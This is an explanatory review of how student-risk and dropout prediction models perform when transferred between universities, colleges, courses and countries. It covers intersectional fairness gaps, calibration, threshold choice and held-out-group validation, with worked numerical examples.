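Intersectional analysis compares groups defined by combinations of characteristics, because a model can perform equally well on average for two groups and still perform poorly for some people in each. Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.80 for minority women and non-minority men but 0.66 for non-minority women and minority men. If the four groups are of similar size, the AUROC may be almost the same for women and men, and for minority and non-minority students. Comparing all four groups shows the gap of 0.14.

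Gardner and colleagues divided students by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority, a category that US universities use in federal reporting. They then calculated

AUC gap = max |AUROC_g − AUROC_h|

where g and h range over the four groups. The gaps were:

| Target | Local model | Direct transfer | Averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.140 | 0.109 to 0.143 | 0.122 | 0.157 |
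| B | 0.311 | 0.241 to 0.356 | 0.255 | 0.308 |
| C | 0.121 | 0.093 to 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.121 |
| D | 0.321 | 0.328 to 0.492 | 0.364 | 0.327 |

The researchers found no significant change in the gap when a university replaced its local model with outside ones. This is only weak evidence that the switch left fairness unchanged. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the change under averaging runs from −0.11 to 0.07 at A and from −0.27 to 0.36 at D, so the data are compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase at D.

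Education studies often have this problem. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated tests for a difference between two groups' ROC curves. Detecting a true AUROC difference of 0.1 with 80% power took about 1,000 test records, split evenly between the groups and between the outcomes. Even with 2,000 records, power was low when 90% of students were in one group or had the same outcome, and at D, 98% of students have the same outcome.

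Gardner and colleagues also report that the gap was significantly above zero in 20 of 24 cases (six models at each of four universities). That overstates the evidence, because the gap is the largest group AUROC minus the smallest, so it is never negative and chance variation alone can make it positive. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that such measures exaggerate disparities, especially when some groups are small. Resampling the data to get an interval does not solve the problem, because it adds more noise to each group's result.

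If the four groups' results are independent and equally precise, and the groups do not truly differ, this bias would make the measured gap average about 1.5 times its standard error, or roughly 0.05 at A and 0.15 at B. The gap would also pass the usual significance test about 20% of the time instead of 5%. Allowing for the choice of the best and worst of four groups raises the cut-off to about 2.6 standard errors. Fifteen of the 24 gaps exceed it, including all six at A and all six at D, although this approximation is unreliable at D because it has few leavers.

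A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The analyst shuffles the group labels among students many times, recalculates the gap each time, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict pupils' answers, uses this method with 200 shuffles and corrects for running 44 tests. Such care is necessary because small samples and unequal groups can inflate a measured disparity even when the groups' true AUROCs are similar, as *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) explains.

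Women outside the underrepresented minorities had the lowest AUROC in 17 of the 24 cases. An audit of only the model's performance on minority students could have missed this. But the six models at each university were tested on the same students, so an unlucky sample of women at one university could affect all six results. The 24 cases are therefore closer to four independent tests than to 24.

Student groups ranked in largely the same order of model performance whichever university supplied the model, and changing the penalty on large coefficients generally did not narrow the gaps between them. This suggests that the gaps depend more on the students at the target university than on where the model was trained. Some groups' outcomes may be harder to predict from the recorded features, or the same chance errors may recur because the models were tested on the same data.

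Gaps were considerably smaller when the researchers grouped students by sex or minority status alone. Averaging over dissimilar subgroups could explain this, but so could sampling error, which produces smaller gaps when there are fewer, larger groups. If a model performs equally well for everyone, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores among four equal-sized groups is about 2.6 times the expected gap between two groups twice their size.

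The AUC gap also ignores how a model ranks students from different groups against each other, which matters if advisers work down a single list. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, measure this with the xAUC disparity:

P(leaver from group 1 ranks above stayer from group 2) − P(leaver from group 2 ranks above stayer from group 1)

The values assumed in the opioid example give 0.80 and 0.49 for the two probabilities, a disparity of 0.31, although the AUROCs within the groups differ by only 0.05. A student in the disadvantaged group who will leave could rank below many students in the other group who will stay.

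### Why an averaged probability can mislead an adviser

All these results concern ranking, and the study does not report calibration.

Suppose the recorded features do not explain why the universities' dropout rates differ. A typical student would then get a prediction close to the source university's own dropout rate: 20% from A's model, 43% from B's, 6% from C's and 2% from D's. Averaging the three outside predictions gives:

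| Target | Averaged prediction for a typical student | Actual dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | (43 + 6 + 2)/3 = 17% | 20% |
| B | (20 + 6 + 2)/3 = 9% | 43% |
| C | (20 + 43 + 2)/3 = 22% | 6% |
| D | (20 + 43 + 6)/3 = 23% | 2% |

An adviser at D would read that a typical student has almost a one-in-four chance of leaving, when the true chance is one in fifty. If B and D both offered help to students with a predicted risk of 20% or more, D would offer it to most of its students, while B would not offer it to a typical student, whose true risk is 43%. The prediction at A is nearly right only because the errors happen to cancel out. AUROC would not reveal any of these errors.

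This is close to a worst case. If better grades and preparation fully explained D's high retention, the outside models would predict low risks for D's students, and the average prediction could be accurate. The actual error probably falls between these two cases. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) reports that calibration worsened between institutions with different outcome rates. A university that knows its dropout rate could correct the average prediction with the odds multiplier from the opioid case.

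Averaging probabilities can also distort the ranking. D's model gives most students risks near 2%, so its predictions differ by only a few points, whereas B's can differ by tens of points. Consider two students and only these two models:

| Student | B's model | D's model | Average of probabilities | Average on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 6% | 23% | 17% |
| Second | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 9% |

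Averaging the probabilities ranks the second student higher, although D's model predicts that the first student's risk is six times the second's and B's model predicts only a modest difference between them. Averaging the log-odds ranks the first student higher. In this study, averaging probabilities could therefore give the most influence to B's model, which was trained on the fewest students.

### A larger test at community colleges

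Gardner and colleagues hoped that well-resourced universities could help poorer institutions, but all four of their sites were universities able to share data for research. In *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling*, Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025) tested the idea at 23 two-year community colleges in one southeastern state. They trained neural networks at these colleges and at four research universities, using records of more than 800,000 students in total, but did not test averaging.

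Direct transfer often lowered AUROC, and the size of the drop depended heavily on which university the model came from. The researchers used public information such as size, demographics, completion rates and cost to score the similarity of each pair of institutions. These scores explained 60% of the variation in the loss of AUROC but only 6% of the variation in the AUC gap between subgroups. A college could therefore use public information to anticipate a loss of overall performance, but not unequal performance across subgroups.

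Noise may explain part of that contrast, because similarity scores can't predict chance errors in small subgroups. The scores also fell into two clusters, perhaps because research universities differ so much from community colleges. If so, the 60% may mostly reflect the difference between the two types of institution.

The model from the most similar institution had a higher AUROC than the average outside model at 21 of the 23 colleges, though generally a lower one than a local model. This test was somewhat circular because the researchers had weighted the similarity scores using AUROC losses at the same colleges. Choosing a model by similarity did not noticeably improve fairness.

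Yao and colleagues then tried sequential training, in which they took the most similar institution's model and continued training it at a second institution with different demographics, using a penalty to preserve what the model had learned at the first. The AUC gap shrank at 8 of the 11 colleges where it had exceeded 0.10. If each gap were equally likely to grow or shrink, 8 or more would shrink about 11% of the time. Large measured gaps also tend to shrink when measured again, because some were large by chance.

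Three methods that adapt a model using the target university's features but not its outcomes often did worse than direct transfer. One of them, pseudo-labelling, trains the model on its own confident predictions as if they were true outcomes, which can reinforce its mistakes.

Setting a separate threshold for each group identified more of the students who left than the default threshold did. It also narrowed the differences in error rates between women and men and between minority and other students. A college can set these thresholds only if it has past outcomes for each group.

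### Other ways to learn from several universities

Luzan and Brooks (2024), in *Evaluation of the Instance Weighting Strategy for Transfer Learning*, had more success with weighting than the psychiatric readmission study. They adjusted a source institution's model to the target's distribution of features, which improved its fit overall and for every demographic group they considered. The adjustment also reduced disparities in a simulated programme that could help only 10% of students. However, this method requires access to both institutions' data, which Gardner and colleagues were trying to avoid.

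Federated learning keeps the records at each site but requires the sites to cooperate repeatedly. Tertulino and Almeida (2025) report an AUROC of about 0.85 for it in *Evaluating Federated Learning for At-Risk Student Prediction*. They simulated the separate sites using one public dataset, so their test did not include the differences in how sites record data, which took Gardner and colleagues a year to reconcile.

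*A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* describes another approach, in which researchers send their code to the institution that holds the data. Researchers at three universities wrote models using made-up records in the same format as the real ones. Staff at Concordia University Wisconsin checked the code, ran it on the records of 720 Concordia students and returned the results.

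The three researchers' models had nearly identical macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 for students who left and the F1 for those who stayed), from 0.690 to 0.695. But each model identified only 37% to 42% of the students who left, or about 15 of the roughly 38 leavers in a test set of the stated size. The similar scores provide little evidence about how well models transfer between universities, because every model was trained and tested on Concordia's students. The study reports no results by sex, race or any other subgroup.

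## Student models moved between courses, schools and countries

The four universities' dropout models used records that most universities keep in some form, such as grades and test scores. Models for a single course often use logs of what students do on the course website instead, known as digital traces. Lecturers shape these traces by deciding which tools to use, when work is due and how much it counts towards the grade. The same behaviour can therefore predict different results in different courses.

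*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* tested such models in three computer science courses at two German universities in the winter of 2023–24. (SRL stands for self-regulated learning, a theory of how students plan and monitor their own work, which guided the choice of features.)

### Three computer science courses

| Course | University | Students | At risk | Reward for completing exercises |
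|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical Computer Science | A | 137 | 62% | Bonus points in the exam |
| Logic | A | 104 | 56% | Bonus points in the exam |
| Logic | B | 148 | 14% | Admission to the exam |

The researchers counted students as at risk if their exam grade was 3.7 or worse, on a scale where 5.0 is a fail, so the category includes some who narrowly passed. The features included the number of submissions, how long before the deadline students started, the number of study sessions and marks on paper exercises. Each week for 12 weeks, the researchers fitted an elastic net (a penalized logistic regression), a random forest and XGBoost to the data collected so far.

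For models trained on University A's Logic course, the elastic net's weekly AUROC in that course was between 0.73 and 0.81. The random forest reached 0.94 to 1.00 and XGBoost 0.77 to 0.99. In other courses, the two flexible models mostly had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.75, no better than the elastic net's:

| Elastic net trained on | Tested on | Weekly AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, A | Theoretical Computer Science, A | 0.70–0.80 in weeks 1–4, 0.53–0.55 mid-semester, 0.71–0.73 late |
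| Logic, A | Logic, B | 0.50–0.64 |
| Theoretical Computer Science, A | Logic, A | 0.63–0.77 |
| Theoretical Computer Science, A | Logic, B | 0.63–0.78 |
| Logic, B | Theoretical Computer Science, A | 0.66–0.74 |
| Logic, B | Logic, A | 0.61–0.71 |

The flexible models' near-perfect scores are misleading because the researchers tested each model on the same students they used to train it. They considered the courses too small to set some students aside for testing. A random forest can largely memorize 104 students, so a score of 1.00 is little evidence of how it would perform for next year's students in the same course. The drop in AUROC in other courses therefore reflects both overfitting and any real difference between the courses.

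Models did not transfer more easily between courses in the same subject. In University B's Logic course, University A's Logic model performed close to chance, and the model from Theoretical Computer Science did better. Some of that difference may be noise, since only about 21 of University B's students were at risk. An AUROC of 0.6 measured on that course has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.74.

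The mid-semester fall in the first row is harder to attribute to chance, because the students and their exam results were the same every week and only the features and the model changed. One possible cause is that Theoretical Computer Science set paper exercises every week and Logic every two weeks, so the same feature could cover different amounts of work.

The universities also differed in ways that could cause outcome shift. Students at University B needed a minimum number of points to sit the exam, and their lecturer reported that they tended to stop submitting work once they had enough. A drop in submissions there could mean that a student had met the requirement, whereas at University A it might mean that the student was falling behind. Measurement shift is also possible, because University B hosted its slides and forum elsewhere and did not log clicks on them.

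### Resetting the threshold

The researchers first chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of students not at risk whom the model does not flag) in the training course. In a course with a very different at-risk rate, this threshold could put nearly all students in the same category. Adjusting it to the target course's at-risk rate substantially improved the classifications. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, stayed the same.

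An invented course of 150 students, 21 of them at risk, shows how this works. The model has an AUROC of 0.70, and its scores follow bell curves. The old threshold is too low for this course, and the new one flags the 21 students with the highest scores:

| Threshold | At risk, flagged | At risk, missed | Not at risk, flagged | Not at risk, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the source course | 19 | 2 | 89 | 40 |
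| Reset to the target's rate | 7 | 14 | 14 | 115 |

Accuracy rises from 39% to 81%, and the share of flagged students who are at risk rises from 18% to 33%. But the model now misses 14 of the 21 at-risk students, and flagging nobody would be more accurate, at 86%. A lecturer with time to contact 60 students would do better to flag the 60 with the highest risk scores, which would catch about 14 of the 21. Flagging the same share of students as are at risk is a sensible default, but the best threshold depends on how much help is available.

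Resetting also requires knowing the at-risk rate before the exam. The researchers used the actual rate and called the result an optimistic upper bound. A lecturer could use last year's rate if the exam and the students have not changed much.

The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an intercept and slope, as in the opioid case. This helped within University A, but the models still overestimated risk at University B, as expected, because the correction was fitted to University A's Logic course, where the at-risk rate was four times as high. Under label shift, the odds multiplier for moving from that course to University B is 0.13, which would turn a predicted risk of 80% into 34%.

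Resetting a single threshold can still leave one group with more false alarms than another. Suppose 30 of the 150 students in the example have jobs and start their work later. This raises their risk scores by three-quarters of a standard deviation, although they are no more likely to do badly. If the lecturer still flags 21 students, about 25% of the working students who are not at risk will be wrongly flagged, compared with 8% of the others. The overall share of flagged students would be right, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

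The study reports no results by subgroup, and its courses were too small to produce reliable ones. Women made up 19% of the students in University B's course, or about 28 people. At the course's average rate, only four of them would have been at risk.

### Holding out whole schools and courses

A random split puts students from every school in both the training and test sets. The model has not seen the test students, but it has seen others from their schools, so the results cannot show how well it would predict at a new school. Researchers can test this by training the model on all schools but one, testing it on the school left out, and repeating the process for each school.

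Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, compared the two kinds of test on public education datasets. One dataset covers 649 pupils from two schools and records their grades in Portuguese classes on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model's R² fell from 0.242 with random splits to −0.097 when the researchers held out whole schools.

R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a very simple prediction, the average grade:

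R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)²/Σ(actual − average)²

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that predicts the average for everyone. An R² of −0.097 means the model's squared error was 9.7% larger than the error from predicting the average. R² can be negative here because it is not calculated by squaring a number.

Ma and Zhang interpret a negative R² as a sign that the model learned patterns that mislead at a new school. That may be so, but predictions that are consistently too high or too low can have the same effect. R² usually compares a model's errors with those from predicting the average of the test data, and a model trained elsewhere is not fitted to that average. Suppose grades at the new school have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the model's R² there would be 0.24 if its average prediction were right. Its mean squared error would then be 0.76 × 9 = 6.84. Raising every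 prediction by 1.75 points adds 1.75² = 3.06 to the error, so R² becomes 1 − 9.90/9 = −0.10. The model still ranks pupils as well as before, and subtracting 1.75 from each prediction would bring R² back to 0.24.

This distinction seems to matter in another of the datasets, which covers 666 students who took an entrance exam, grouped by the education board that oversaw their schooling. Holding out whole boards lowered a linear model's R² from 0.438 to −0.060, but a logistic regression kept much of its ability to rank students, with its AUROC falling only from 0.76 to 0.70.

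The two-school average R² of −0.097 comes from only two tests, which gave −0.206 and 0.012. Holding out the larger school also left only 226 pupils for training, compared with 519 in a random split, so some of the decline may come from having less data. Like the linear model, a random forest and boosted trees predicted poorly, with R² values of 0.018 and −0.057.

Three of the other datasets held up much better:

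| Dataset | Records | Groups held out | R², random split | R², whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open University Learning Analytics (OULAD) | 32,593 | 22 course cohorts | 0.471 | 0.410 |
| Dropout | 3,630 | 16 programmes | 0.651 | 0.527 |
| xAPI-Edu (engagement in online learning) | 480 | 12 subjects | 0.614 | 0.484 |

These datasets have more groups, and their features are more closely related to the outcome. For example, OULAD includes assessment scores, which partly determine whether a student passes. A held-out course is also an easier test for a model than a different institution if the courses share staff, rules and software.

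Group-based tests can fail for purely technical reasons too. The xAPI-Edu model's R² was −2.03 until the researchers removed the features that recorded each student's subject. When they held out a subject, that subject's indicator was zero for every training student, so the model could not estimate a sensible coefficient for that indicator.

The audit's groups are schools, courses, subjects and education boards. Its results do not show whether a model that failed at a new school failed equally for girls and boys or for richer and poorer pupils.

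### An early-alert model at four partner colleges

Jayaprakash, Moody and colleagues (2014), in *Early Alert of Academically At-Risk Students*, deployed a transferred model. They trained a logistic regression at Marist College, a liberal arts college in New York State, to identify students who would get less than a C in a course. The most important features were the student's marks so far in the course and overall grade average. On later Marist students, the model had a recall (sensitivity) of about 84% and a false positive rate of about 13%.

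In 2012 the model was used at two community colleges in California and two historically Black universities in the South. At three of them, recall ranged from 61% to 84.5% and averaged 74.5%. At the fourth, North Carolina A&T, recall was only 45% to 56%. The false positive rate across the partner colleges averaged 26% and reached 43%.

The model caught fewer at-risk students and raised more false alarms, so resetting its threshold could not have restored both rates. If the scores follow bell curves, these averages imply that AUROC fell from about 0.93 to about 0.80. The model was still useful, and Jayaprakash and colleagues were encouraged by how well it transferred between such different colleges. They suggest it transferred well because current marks and past grades matter at every college.

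They attribute the extra false alarms to the larger share of at-risk students at the partner colleges. A larger share alone would not raise the false positive rate, which is calculated only from students who are not at risk. A more likely reason is that many students who passed at the partner colleges had records resembling those of at-risk students at Marist.

The alerts may also have affected the results. Instructors in two of the three study groups emailed flagged students to offer advice or support, and at-risk students in those groups finished with average grades of about 71%, compared with 66% in the control group. If an email helped a flagged student pass, that correct warning would count as a false alarm.

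The study compares recall between colleges but not between groups of students within a college. The colleges' racial make-up does not explain the differences in recall. Savannah State, where 94% of students were Black, was one of the three colleges with higher recall, while 89% of students were Black at North Carolina A&T. A separate analysis of students with federal need-based grants measured whether the emails helped them, but not how accurate the predictions were.

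### A US model in 65 countries

In *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a random forest on 5,712 US students to identify the top tenth in science, then applied it to students in 65 countries. They used data from the 2015 round of PISA, the same international survey as the financial-literacy study.

The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a model that guesses at random or flags nobody. It was 71.6% in the US and averaged 60.2% elsewhere, ranging from 74% in Sweden to 50% in Indonesia. Balanced accuracy correlated strongly (0.86) with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and education.

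Models trained on each country's own students were significantly more accurate, and their accuracy was unrelated to the index, so achievement was no harder to predict in less developed countries. The relation between the features and achievement differed between countries, as in outcome shift. Enjoyment of science and personal aspiration were strong predictors in the US. In less developed countries they mattered less, and access to computers for science simulations mattered more.

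Some of the drop could have come from using a US threshold. If few students in a country resemble top US students, the model will flag hardly anyone, and balanced accuracy will be near 50% even if the model ranks students well. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. They also replaced missing answers with US medians, as someone without local data might have to, and this probably made the US model worse in countries unlike the US.

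Because the main results treat each country as a single population, they cannot show whether the US model failed for most Indonesian students or mainly for the poorer ones. If the model worked badly for poor students in every country, including the US, it would also be less accurate in countries with more poor students.

### Emotion detectors for urban, suburban and rural students

Unlike these studies, Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) focused mainly on subgroups in *Population validity for educational data mining models*. They built detectors of students' emotional states and tested how well they generalized between urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on all three groups worked better for these students than detectors trained on one group. The detectors generalized better between urban and suburban students than to rural students.

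Adding data from every group helped but did not remove the gap. A developer who tested an urban detector only on suburban students would have overestimated its performance in rural schools.

A larger study had more reassuring results. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained emotion detectors on data from 69,174 students who used an online mathematics platform over a school year. They grouped the students by demographics and by typical platform use. Detectors trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and separate detectors for each group were only slightly better than a single detector for everyone.

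The two studies divided students differently, so they do not necessarily conflict. Groups based partly on platform use may each contain students from many kinds of school, so a detector trained on one group could already have learned from some rural students. A test that held out all the rural schools would show whether the larger sample had solved the problem that Ocumpaugh and colleagues found.
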